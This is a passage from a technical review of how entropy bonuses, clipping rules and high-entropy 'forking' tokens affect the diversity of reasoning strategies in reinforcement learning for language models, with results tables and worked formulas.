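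Jiang and colleagues' method, SIREN, restricts the tokens in a similar way and applies the bonus only at the positions with the highest entropy in each solution. (A later section discusses whether such positions mark choices of strategy.) SIREN penalises entropy's distance from its level at the start of training, rather than pushing it ever higher. This anchor keeps entropy from exploding. Without it, average accuracy fell from 46.1% to 30.6%, but the anchor alone gave only 43.6%, slightly less than training with no entropy term.

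Shen's version, AEnt, comes with an analysis of how much an entropy bonus can reduce reward. If V is the vocabulary size, T the solution length and M the number of optimal texts, the bonus can reduce reward by up to β(T ln V − ln M), in addition to the error left by incomplete training. The possible loss grows with vocabulary size and solution length, and shrinks when more texts are optimal. The bound is too loose to estimate the actual loss. With β = 0.01, T = 1,000 and V = 150,000, the βT ln V term alone is 119, in a task where the reward is at most 1. A synthetic test supports the predicted effect of M. With 100,000 possible actions, a standard bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when fewer were.

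AEnt therefore drops the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary before computing entropy, a step Shen calls clamping. It also raises β when this clamped entropy falls below a set range and lowers β when it rises above. Dropping a third of a 150,000-token vocabulary still leaves 100,000 tokens, so it is a little surprising that clamping would help much. Yet a fixed β with clamping scored about as well as an adaptive one. Adapting β mainly kept entropy and solution length from growing out of control.

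Cheng and colleagues take a different route and change each token's advantage:

A′ = A + min(αH, |A|/κ)

They treat H, the entropy at that token's position, as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. At a position split evenly between two tokens, H = 0.693. With their settings of α = 0.4 and κ = 2, the advantage there rises from 1.29 to 1.57 in a correct rollout from the earlier example of eight, and from −0.77 to −0.49 in an incorrect one. The update therefore reinforces uncertain choices more strongly when the answer is right and penalizes them less when it is wrong.

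This term doesn't reward the policy for staying uncertain. Strongly reinforcing an uncertain choice makes the policy more certain of it, and entropy at step 2,000 was lower with the term (0.17) than without it (0.34). Even so, a general 7-billion-parameter model's pass@256 on AIME 2024 was 56.7% with the term, compared with 46.7% without it and 50.0% with a standard bonus. The contest has 30 problems, so the ten-point gain is three problems. For a mathematics-specialised model, pass@256 fell from 83.3% to 80.0% with the term.

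The gain in pass@k also didn't appear in Jin and colleagues' experiments. Average pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks was 71.0% with the term and 71.3% with plain GRPO, and entropy collapsed slightly further with the term. Cheng and colleagues used a looser clipping limit, which itself keeps entropy up and may explain the difference.

*DyJR* (2026) protects particular solutions instead of using a general entropy bonus. It stores correct rollouts that are at most eight training steps old, along with the probabilities the policy gave their tokens at the time. An extra loss discourages the current policy from moving far from those probabilities. The paper uses a standard entropy bonus as a control.

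The table shows average single-attempt accuracy (%) for each study's ordinary training, the same training with a standard entropy bonus, and the study's own alternative.

| Study and alternative | Model size and test | No bonus | Standard bonus | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, trust region | 1.5B, MATH | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, trust region | 7B, MATH | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
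| Jiang and colleagues, SIREN | 7B, five benchmarks | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Shen, AEnt | 1.5B, six benchmarks | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Shen, AEnt | 1.5B distilled, six benchmarks | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Cheng and colleagues, advantage term | 7B, four benchmarks | 33.4 | 34.3 | 35.2 |
| *DyJR*, replay | 4B, six benchmarks | 29.8 | 29.7 | 34.1 |

The standard bonus changed average accuracy by less than one point in every row, which agrees with the small effect that Fu and colleagues found. The alternatives did better throughout, though each comparison comes from the people who designed the alternative, and most of the gains are under three points. *DyJR* reports a larger gain of 4.3 points. Its figures for plain GRPO and replay are averages of three runs, but its bonus figure comes from a single run whose β the paper does not record. A separate run with a dynamic bonus reached 30.3%. A stronger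 or better-timed bonus might have done more, so the test is evidence against only the configuration it used.

Jin and colleagues used an adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its starting level. With four updates per batch of rollouts, average pass@64 on the mathematics benchmarks was 73.8% with the bonus and 71.3% for GRPO without it. But the bonus was not the only way to keep that breadth, since GRPO without it reached 74.4% when they made only one update per batch.

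### Strategy counts

None of these studies counted strategies in a model trained with an entropy bonus (standard, restricted or adaptive) or with Cheng and colleagues' advantage term.

These papers offer only indirect evidence of more diverse strategies. Huang and colleagues report accuracy and the average probability of the most likely token, which fell from about 0.99 with ordinary training to 0.92 with the 99% trust region on mathematics. Jiang and colleagues infer greater diversity from pass@k and from perplexity, a measure of how improbable the original model finds the trained model's solutions. SIREN's solutions had higher perplexity than those from the other training methods they compared, but unusual wording raises perplexity just as an unusual strategy does. Cheng and colleagues counted words such as "because" and sentences in which the model checks its own work, and found more of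 both, but a model can check its work without changing its strategy.

*DyJR* counted strategies for the base model, plain GRPO and replay, but not for the model trained with an entropy bonus. A language-model judge sorted 16 solutions to each of 50 mathematics problems by strategy. The average was 2.6 strategies per problem for the base model, 1.3 after GRPO and 2.2 with replay, including coherent strategies that led to wrong answers. *DyJR* also tested diversity on database queries, but that experiment had no run with the bonus either. Counting strategies for the bonus-trained model would have taken little extra work, since the model already existed.

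The theory gives some reason to expect few new strategies from an entropy bonus. Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens deals with leakage, but a trust region of two tokens can still contain only synonyms, such as "so" and "thus". Adjusting β changes how much randomness the policy keeps without directing it towards new strategies. Shen proposes, as future work, grouping similar tokens before computing entropy. That would remove the reward for swapping one synonym for another, but the bonus would still reward paraphrases that span several tokens.

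## What do changes to clipping do?

Engineers can also raise token entropy without a bonus, by changing the clipping rule that GRPO already contains. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. After the first update, the policy in training is no longer the policy that wrote the batch, so the rollouts become a less reliable guide to it. Clipping limits how far one batch can push the policy. For every token in every rollout, it uses the probability ratio

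r = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the batch and π_new is the current one. The token contributes this amount to the objective:

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)·A )

A is the rollout's advantage, and the clip function replaces r with the nearer limit if r falls outside the range. With the usual setting of 0.2 for both ε's, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

In the earlier example of eight rollouts, each correct one had an advantage of +1.29. A token in a correct rollout contributes 1.29r to the objective until its ratio r reaches 1.2. Above that, the contribution stays at 1.55 and the gradient is zero. A token in an incorrect rollout, with an advantage of −0.77, stops contributing a gradient once r drops below 0.8. So the upper limit affects only tokens with positive advantages, and the lower limit affects only tokens with negative ones. Neither limit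 has an effect on the first update, when every ratio is 1. On later updates, changes made for other tokens can still push a token's ratio past either limit.

### Why the upper limit binds on rare tokens

The upper clipping limit is a ratio, here 1.2, so a rare token's probability can rise only slightly. A token with probability 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 before clipping removes its gradient. The limit never stops a token that starts above 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83, because its probability would have to exceed 1. For example, a token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08.

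*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses this example to motivate clip-higher, which raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. The token at 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 in one batch. The limit applies to each batch separately, so the gains compound. If a token hit the limit in every batch, it would need 22 batches to climb from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. In practice it would take much longer, because the policy has to sample the token first, and clip-higher does nothing for a token that no rollout contains. At a probability of 0.01, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts picks the token at a given position is about 8%.

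In *DAPO*'s experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, which fits the argument. Clip-higher stopped the entropy collapse, and adding it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. *DAPO* also attributes more diverse samples to clip-higher, but the evidence is an entropy curve, not a count of strategies.

### Two limits with opposite effects

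*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of the two clipping limits. "Clip-high" refers to the effect of the upper limit when it acts. It is easy to confuse with "clip-higher", which loosens that limit and so weakens clip-high.

| | Effect on token entropy |
|---|---|
| Upper limit acts (clip-high) | lowers it |
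| Upper limit loosened (clip-higher) | raises it |
| Lower limit acts (clip-low) | raises it |
| Lower limit loosened | lowers it |

The effect of clipping is easiest to see when rewards are random, as when a coin toss decides each rollout's reward. Training then raises the probability of rare tokens about as often as it lowers it, and without clipping these changes cancel on average. The upper limit cuts some of the increases short, so rare tokens lose probability on balance and the distribution sharpens. The lower limit cuts decreases short and has the opposite effect.

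For one idealised kind of update, Park and colleagues derive the expected change in entropy at one position under random rewards:

ΔH ∝ c_low(S_low − H) − c_high(S_high − H)

Here c_low and c_high are the probabilities of drawing a token past the lower and upper limits, respectively. S_low and S_high are the averages of −ln π over those tokens, and the entropy H is the average of −ln π over all tokens. The signs in the table therefore hold if the tokens past the limits are rarer than average. If one token has probability 99% and another has 1%, H is 0.056 and the rare token's −ln π is 4.6, so the rare token easily meets the condition.

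The proof requires one token to dominate the position, with a probability of at least 98.7% for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. When Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, a single token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The theorem thus covers most positions, but not the uncertain ones, where a choice between strategies seems most likely. The dominance does seem to matter, since random rewards left entropy roughly constant in a model with freshly initialised weights, whose next-token distribution is nearly uniform.

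Entropy changed as predicted when pretrained models were trained with random rewards. With both clipping limits at their usual values, the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Entropy rose when the upper limit was removed. The random rewards carried no information about any solution, so a change in token entropy can be a by-product of the clipping rule. A rise in entropy after loosening the upper limit therefore doesn't show that the policy has found anything new.

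Real rewards also lower entropy. When they were used, removing the upper limit left entropy higher than in the ordinary run, though it still fell over training. To isolate the effect of clipping under real rewards, Park and colleagues copied a model after its first update on a batch and made the second update with neither limit, one, or both. In that single update, the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006.

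Jin and colleagues found the same pattern with a 7-billion-parameter model. Entropy was highest with clip-higher, followed by no clipping, and it collapsed furthest when they loosened only the lower limit. More updates per batch made entropy fall faster under the usual limits and rise faster under clip-higher.

Removing the upper limit also improved results over repeated attempts. Over three runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, Park and colleagues measured an average pass@32 of 58.5% without the upper limit and 53.5% with both limits, while single-attempt accuracy hardly changed (38.2% against 38.0%). Removing the lower limit reduced both scores. Park and colleagues interpret the higher pass@32 as a sign of genuine exploration. It is evidence that the model solves more problems in 32 attempts, but the extra solutions need not use new strategies.

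### The covariance formula

Clipping is one influence on entropy among several. Cui and colleagues give a formula for the effect of any small update on the entropy at one position:

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π, Δz)

Δz is the change in each token's logit, and the covariance is taken over tokens drawn from the policy. The formula follows from the gradient in the previous section, ∂H/∂zₖ = −pₖ(ln pₖ + H). Multiplying each token's gradient by its logit change and summing gives −Σₖ pₖ(ln pₖ + H)Δzₖ. Since the average of ln pₖ under the policy is −H, this sum is the negative covariance of ln p and Δz.

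If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, raising the common token's logit by 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.02 nats, and raising the rare token's logit by 0.1 increases it by the same amount. In the simplest policy-gradient update, a token's logit changes by the learning rate times the token's probability times its advantage, so entropy falls when the likely tokens also have high advantages. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between likelihood and advantage stayed positive throughout a training run and was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence better predicts success.

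*Not All Entropy Is Equal* tested the formula on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints. The formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. Since the formula takes the actual logit changes as its input, this mainly confirms that the approximation is good and doesn't explain why the logits changed.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

To act on the covariance directly, Cui and colleagues give every token in a batch its own score:

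(ln π(token) − batch average of ln π) × (A − batch average of A)

A few tokens have enormous scores. At the first step of training a 7-billion-parameter model, the average was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. The two methods restrain such tokens in different ways:

- Clip-Cov picks tokens at random from those scoring between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch, and removes their gradient.
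- KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens, 0.2% of the batch for the 7-billion model and 0.02% for a 32-billion one, and penalises any move away from the probability they had under π_old.

It is worth working out which tokens these are. Suppose the batch average of ln π is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero:

| Token's probability | Score in a correct rollout (A = +1.29) | Score in an incorrect rollout (A = −0.77) |
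|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | +0.39 | −0.23 |
| 0.01 | −5.6 | +3.3 |

Only the rare token in the incorrect rollout falls in Clip-Cov's range. Reinforcing a common token in a correct rollout also sharpens the distribution, but the token's score stays small because ln π can't exceed zero. Measurements in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* are consistent with this. After GRPO training, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 83–92% of the positive covariance in incorrect rollouts, compared with about 10% in correct rollouts. So Clip-Cov seems mainly to stop training from suppressing rare tokens in incorrect rollouts, whereas clip-higher lets training promote rare tokens in correct ones.

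Cui and colleagues compared average accuracy (%) over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov kept entropy at more than ten times the level where GRPO's plateaued. Clip-higher also raised entropy, but its runs became unstable and accuracy later declined. In these experiments, accuracy had no consistent relationship with the level of entropy maintained.

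Reports of Clip-Cov's stability are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning after pretraining, reports that the same Clip-Cov settings kept entropy in a band that fell slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run whose accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as solutions ran on to the length limit. By then almost every rollout failed, so most updates had no difference in reward to learn from and no tokens in Clip-Cov's range. This was one run with one random seed, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

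### Entropy explosion on hard problems

Raising the upper clipping limit can also increase entropy without helping the model solve more problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems it almost never solved in up to 128 attempts. When they raised the limit, entropy rose sharply, but the model solved about as many of the problems as it did with ordinary training.

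They attribute this to how rarely the policy succeeds. A correct rollout on such a problem consists partly of tokens to which the policy assigns low probability, and a looser clipping limit allows updates to raise those probabilities by a large amount. One or a few gradient steps can't make the whole solution likely, and some of its tokens gain far more probability than others. These are often words such as "Wait" and "maybe" that signal a change of direction. The policy's usual continuations become less likely before it has learned the successful one, so the next batch starts from a more random policy.

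Such words raise entropy mostly by making the text after them more uncertain. If "Wait" goes from 1% to 5% at a position with one other option, the entropy there rises from 0.056 to 0.199 nats. If each of the next 20 positions has one nat more entropy after "Wait" than after the other option, the increase of 4 percentage points adds another 0.8 nats to sequence entropy. After "Wait", the model might try a new strategy or just recheck its arithmetic.

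Qu and colleagues offer this explanation after the fact, and the entropy curves alone don't establish it. It is compatible with the higher pass@32 that Park and colleagues found, because their model could already solve many of its problems and so had far more correct rollouts to learn from.

### Rare tokens and rare strategies

None of these rules can distinguish a rollout that rephrases a familiar solution from one that uses a different strategy. They use only a token's probability (now, when the policy generated it, or both) and its rollout's advantage. GRPO compares the rollouts for a problem with one another, but only by their rewards. Suppose two correct rollouts for the quadratic each contain a token that had a probability of 0.01. In one rollout the token is the word "thus", and in the other it begins a factorisation. Clip-higher lets both probabilities rise to 0.0128, and the two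 tokens get the same covariance score.

Changes to clipping may protect rare strategies without identifying the tokens that open them. A rare strategy probably opens with a rare token, so a rule that protects all rare tokens protects that one too. The random-reward result gives some support to this argument. When two strategies succeed equally often, the reward doesn't favor either, and the upper clipping limit should slowly make the rarer one less likely. Loosening the limit should slow that decline.

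But the same protection applies to every rare synonym, and a solution usually offers many more choices of wording than of strategy. Most of the added entropy could therefore be variation in wording, even if the reply is correct. Clip-Cov also protects at most one token in 5,000, chosen at random from a larger eligible group, so a token that opens a rare strategy would usually be unprotected in any given batch.

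A later section gives strategy counts for models trained with DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. The DAPO counts can't separate the effect of clip-higher from DAPO's other changes, which affect the choice of training problems and how the loss is averaged.

Researchers could test this directly by training the same model under three settings, with several seeds for each. The first would use an upper limit of 1.2, the second would use 1.28, and the third would use 1.28 for most tokens but 1.2 for tokens that open a strategy. To find those tokens, researchers could sample several continuations from a rare token and from its most likely alternative, then check whether the strategies differ. They would then count the strategies in equal numbers of correct solutions to the same problems. If the reply is right, the second setting should keep more strategies than the other two. If the third keeps as many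 as the second, the benefit doesn't come from protecting the openings of rare strategies.

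## Do high-entropy tokens mark choices of strategy?

Average entropy over all positions can hide a few important decisions, so the entropy of individual positions may be more informative. A policy may choose its strategy at a small number of positions, and high entropy would show where they are. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this view.

### The evidence for forking tokens

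Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, solve problems from two years of the AIME contest and measured the entropy at more than a million token positions. About half the positions had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and 20% had more than 0.672 nats, which is roughly the entropy of a 60/40 choice between two tokens. The common tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Wang and colleagues called the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they seemed to determine where the reasoning went next.

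They then sampled with one temperature at positions where entropy was above 0.672 nats and another everywhere else. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions reduced accuracy much more than lowering it at the others. Raising it at the high-entropy positions gave much better results than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could turn the output into nonsense.

Finally, they trained three base models with DAPO, but updated only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks and average solution length.

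| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens (%) | Accuracy, top 20% (%) | Length, all tokens | Length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| 14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| 32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

On AIME 2025, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 45.6% to 56.7%. Updating only on the other 80% of tokens made the 8-billion-parameter model much worse. The high-entropy positions changed little during training. In solutions written by the trained 14-billion-parameter model, about 87% of its high-entropy positions were also high-entropy for the base model. RLVR therefore seems to mostly change token choices at positions where the base model already has high entropy.

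These experiments make a strong case that high-entropy positions matter for learning, but Wang and colleagues didn't count strategies, and other explanations are possible. When an update reinforces a token with probability p, the direct effect on its logit is proportional to 1 − p. Averaged over the tokens a policy samples, this factor is 0.48 at a position where two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and 0.02 where they have probabilities of 99% and 1%. Positions where the policy is nearly certain therefore contribute little to the update, so leaving them out would do little harm even if every high-entropy position were a choice between synonyms.

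That doesn't explain why leaving them out helped the larger models, but the gain may depend on the training setup. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tried the same method on a 14-billion-parameter model. With eight updates per batch of rollouts, the method scored 55.9% and GRPO scored 51.1%. With one update per batch, the method scored 57.5% and GRPO scored 57.4%.

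Synonyms could explain only part of the temperature experiment's results. They could account for the effect of raising the temperature, because extra randomness is harmless when choosing between "so" and "thus" but can cause errors inside a number. They can't explain why lowering the temperature reduced accuracy, so some high-entropy choices must affect whether the model answers correctly. But such a choice could help by making the model check its work, without changing its strategy.

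### Which tokens have high entropy?

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) also reports connectives such as "since" and "therefore" at high-entropy positions, in both correct and incorrect solutions, but more cautiously calls these positions "candidate forks". *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports mainly transition words too, but its list includes only complete English words, which excludes formatting and fragments of formulas.

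Huang and colleagues got a different list when they included all tokens. Tokens such as "sqrt", "times" and line breaks dominated the top 1% by entropy at the start of training. Words that often change the direction of the reasoning, such as "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", were common among the 1% of tokens with the lowest probability.

The two lists are compatible because Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy of each word, whereas Huang and colleagues selected individual positions with extreme values. A common symbol can appear many times among those positions even if its average entropy is low. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) found both kinds of token at high-entropy positions and separated them by how widely the model spread its attention over the earlier text. "Maybe", "Wait" and "First" tended to go with concentrated attention, and "frac", "sqrt" and "theta" with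 diffuse attention.

A solution can also change direction at a low-entropy position, because entropy depends on the policy's whole distribution there, not on which token it samples. If "so" has a probability of 97% and "Wait" has 3%, the entropy is 0.135 nats, far below Wang and colleagues' threshold. Yet a solution with 30 such positions has a 60% chance of containing at least one "Wait".

Huang and colleagues' training method, Lp-Reg, protects tokens of this kind. It looks for very unlikely tokens in rollouts with negative advantages and ignores, as noise, those with less than 2% of the probability of the most likely token at the same position. For the rest, it adds a penalty that keeps training from pushing their probabilities towards zero. With one update per batch, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 60.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.4% for GRPO. With eight updates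 per batch, Lp-Reg scored 57.1%, slightly below KL-Cov's 57.3%.

When Huang and colleagues applied the same protection to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy, accuracy didn't improve, and entropy collapsed after an initial spike. This is good evidence that high-entropy tokens differ from low-probability ones, and that protecting the low-probability ones was more useful in this setup. It is weaker evidence about strategies, because they tracked the frequency of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", not the methods that followed. Under ordinary GRPO, "wait" came to appear mostly where the policy already gave it a high probability, so it may no longer mark a change of direction.

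Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split the entropy at each position into three parts. They put connectives and formatting tokens in one group, called the scaffold, and all other tokens in another, called the content. If s is the probability that the next token belongs to the scaffold, then

H = h(s) + s·H_scaffold + (1 − s)·H_content

The terms measure uncertainty about whether to write a scaffold token, which scaffold token to write, and which content token to write. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a connective or go straight to the next calculation. It has four equally likely connectives, and the calculation is almost settled, with an entropy of 0.08 nats. The total entropy is 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.39 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 1.43 nats. A position where only the content is uncertain, with an entropy of 1.34 nats, has a lower total even though its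 content entropy is about 16 times as high.

In models trained heavily on mathematics or on the outputs of reasoning models, the scaffold accounted for 26–41% of the top 20% of positions by entropy. In one reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane measured 0.81 nats of mutual information between the connective and the first content token after it, so the choice of connective does affect what comes next. But an effect on one content token doesn't show that the connective determines the strategy.

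Research on shortening reasoning traces has also reached no consensus on what entropy marks. Some methods delete low-entropy text as redundant, while others keep it as the most useful part. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested both approaches on six models. Keeping the sentences with the highest or lowest entropy generally preserved accuracy no better than keeping random sentences. This is evidence against entropy as a general measure of importance, but only weak evidence against the claim that high-entropy tokens mark forks in the reasoning, because the text after a fork usually shows which way the model went even if the fork itself is deleted.

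### Close calls and long tails

Another problem is that very different distributions can have high entropy. An even split between two tokens gives 0.69 nats. If one token has 90% of the probability and the other 10% is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, the entropy is higher, at 1.02 nats, even though the next token is hardly in doubt.

*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the margin between the two most likely tokens, M = p₁ − p₂. The margin is zero for the even split and about 0.9 for the long tail. Of 4,000 synthetic distributions, those with margins between 0.3 and 0.4 mostly had entropies anywhere from 1.5 to 4.8 nats. These distributions don't show how often a language model produces long tails. The problem is probably worst after training with an entropy bonus, which can move probability into the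 tail.

Liu and colleagues' training method gives close calls more of the credit when a rollout's advantage is positive and less of the penalty when it is negative. Average accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter model rose from 29.4% with GRPO to 36.0%, but its solutions also grew from about 1,200 tokens to 3,300. Liu and colleagues compared the method only with plain GRPO, so they don't claim that the margin is better than entropy for finding forks. The margin also can't distinguish a choice between synonyms from a choice between strategies, since either can be a close call.

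### Branching at uncertain positions

If high-entropy tokens are important forks, restarting a solution from them should be a good way to find new solutions. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) tested this in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, using a 3-billion-parameter model on AIME 2026. For each problem, they took one solution, chose four branch points in it, and sampled four continuations from each point. The pass rate is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the resulting 17 solutions. They also measured how much the continuations from each branch point differed, using the distance between their embeddings.

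| Rule for choosing branch points | Pass rate (%) | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0 | 0.080 |
| Evenly spaced | 13.3 | 0.085 |
| Highest token entropy | 12.0 | 0.107 |
| Highest token entropy, at least 5% of the solution apart | 14.0 | 0.104 |
| Highest token entropy, at least 10% apart | 15.3 | 0.101 |
| Highest sentence entropy | 17.3 | 0.105 |

Choosing branch points by token entropy did worse than spacing them evenly, which uses no information about uncertainty, apparently because high-entropy tokens cluster together. Nearly 24% of the pairs of branch points chosen by token entropy were separated by no more than 5% of the solution's length, compared with 9% for random points. Branching four times within one uncertain passage mostly produces new attempts at that same passage. Forcing the branch points apart recovered much of the lost performance.

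The researchers got better results still when they branched from the start of the sentences with the highest sentence entropy, which is the average entropy of all tokens in a sentence. They take this as a sign that meaningful decisions are easier to locate by sentence than by token. The evidence is thin, because the test covered 30 problems five times each, and the gap between 15.3% and 17.3% is three successes out of 150.

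Branching on token entropy gave the highest embedding distance but one of the lowest pass rates, so variety right after a branch point doesn't guarantee that a search finds new solutions. Sentence entropy had a smaller advantage when Yu and colleagues used the branching rules in training. Pass@8 on MATH500 was 81.7% with sentence entropy, 80.3% with token entropy and 81.6% with random branch points.

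### The opening word

Solutions can also diverge at a word that looks trivial. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) studied the first word of a solution, usually "First", "Let" or "To". On school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the most likely first word an average probability of 0.653 and the 20th most likely 0.000013. Forcing the model to start with the 20th most likely word reduced accuracy only from 87.7% to 85.4%.

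The openers also affected the rest of the solution. Kim and No removed the first token and compared the remaining texts by embedding. Solutions that started from the 20th-ranked first token were more varied than ordinary samples, and those that started from a random choice among the top 20 were the most varied. However, embeddings can also reflect style, and Kim and No didn't count strategies.

These alternatives barely affect entropy. A token with a probability of 0.000013 adds only 0.00015 nats to the entropy at its position, no matter how good the solutions that follow it are. Eight ordinary rollouts have about a 0.01% chance of including it.

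Kim and No's method, REFT, picks four openers at random from the top 20 and divides the rollouts evenly between them. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with a model trained using the same procedure at the highest-entropy position among the first 64 tokens:

| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.5 | 98.6 |
| GRPO, varied first token | 86.3 | 99.4 |
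| GRPO, varied highest-entropy token | 85.4 | 98.0 |

Varying the highest-entropy token helped on single attempts but lowered pass@64. The comparison is slightly biased against high-entropy tokens, because almost any opener can start a reasonable solution, while in the middle of a sentence perhaps only two or three of the top 20 tokens make sense. Choosing among all 20 there will often derail the solution.

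### From a local fork to a strategic one

Whether a token is a fork depends on what follows it. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, had already used the term "forking token" in this sense and tested for such tokens directly. They took one text written by GPT-3.5, replaced each token in turn with its likely alternatives, sampled many continuations from each, and checked whether the distribution of final answers changed. They found forks at words with obvious consequences, such as a year, but also at punctuation marks and at a choice between "that" and "who".

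This test can't find forks between correct strategies, such as factoring and the quadratic formula, because they give the same answer. To find those forks, researchers would have to compare the strategies used in the continuations, as in the clipping experiment proposed in the previous section.

Entropy does limit how much a choice can reveal about strategy. Let Xₜ be the token at position t, Y_<t the text before it, and Z the strategy of the finished solution. Learning Xₜ reduces the uncertainty about Z by the mutual information I(Z; Xₜ | Y_<t), which can't exceed the entropy at that position. If the complete text determines the strategy, these reductions add up on average to the entropy of the strategies:

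Σₜ I(Z; Xₜ | Y_<t) = H(Z)

Suppose solutions to a problem have 5,000 tokens and divide evenly among four strategies. If 20% of the positions have at least 0.672 nats of entropy each, those 1,000 positions have at least 672 nats in total. The choice of strategy accounts for ln 4 = 1.39 nats, or about 0.2% of that. A long solution may also try and abandon several strategies, but even ten more choices among four would add only 13.9 nats.

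So almost all the entropy at forking tokens must come from something other than the choice of strategy, even if every such choice happens at a forking token. High-entropy tokens are still a reasonable place to start looking for choices between strategies that a policy uses often, since an even choice between two strategies at a single token means an entropy of at least 0.69 nats at that token. Entropy is a poor guide to strategies the policy rarely tries, because they may begin with a token so unlikely that it barely affects the entropy.

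## What do distinct answers and pass@k say about strategies?

The automatic check in RLVR extracts a final answer from every rollout, so engineers can count how many different answers a policy gives to a problem, or compute pass@k, without reading the solutions. Neither measure changes when a solution uses "thus" instead of "so", which is an advantage over token entropy. But a final answer reveals little about the strategy used to reach it.

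### Counting distinct answers

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted the distinct answers that accumulate over a whole training run. They counted mathematically equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as one. With eight rollouts per problem in each pass through the data, ten passes yield 80 solutions to each problem. They compared the number of distinct answers among the accumulated solutions with the number among equally many samples from the base model.

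For both an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the training run produced fewer distinct answers than the base model. This was true even on problems the run had not yet solved, although GRPO gets no reward signal from an unsolved problem. Song and colleagues conclude that when a policy's answers become less varied on problems it can solve, they also become less varied on other problems.

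The comparison may be imperfect, since the training run and the base model can leave different problems unsolved. But *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports a similar result for two smaller Qwen models. With 256 responses per question, the entropy of the final answers fell after RLVR at every difficulty level, including questions the base model almost never solved.

If a problem has one right answer, the entropy of the final answer A splits into two parts:

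H(A) = h(p) + (1 − p)·H(A | wrong)

Here p is the success rate and h(p) is the uncertainty about success, as before. Correct solutions add no further term because they all share one answer. If three of eight rollouts are correct and the other five give five different wrong answers, H(A) is 0.66 + 0.625 × ln 5 = 1.67 nats. If all eight are correct, H(A) is zero. Answer entropy can therefore fall just because a policy becomes more accurate. On a problem the policy never solves, p is zero, so a fall in answer entropy means its wrong answers have become less varied.

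Answer entropy and token entropy can also move in opposite directions. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that some RLVR models had higher token entropy than their base models but lower answer entropy. The two measures can rank benchmarks differently too. For one training method in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), answer entropy was higher on one benchmark than on another (4.88 versus 1.64), but token entropy was lower (0.065 versus 0.087).

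### Rewarding new answers

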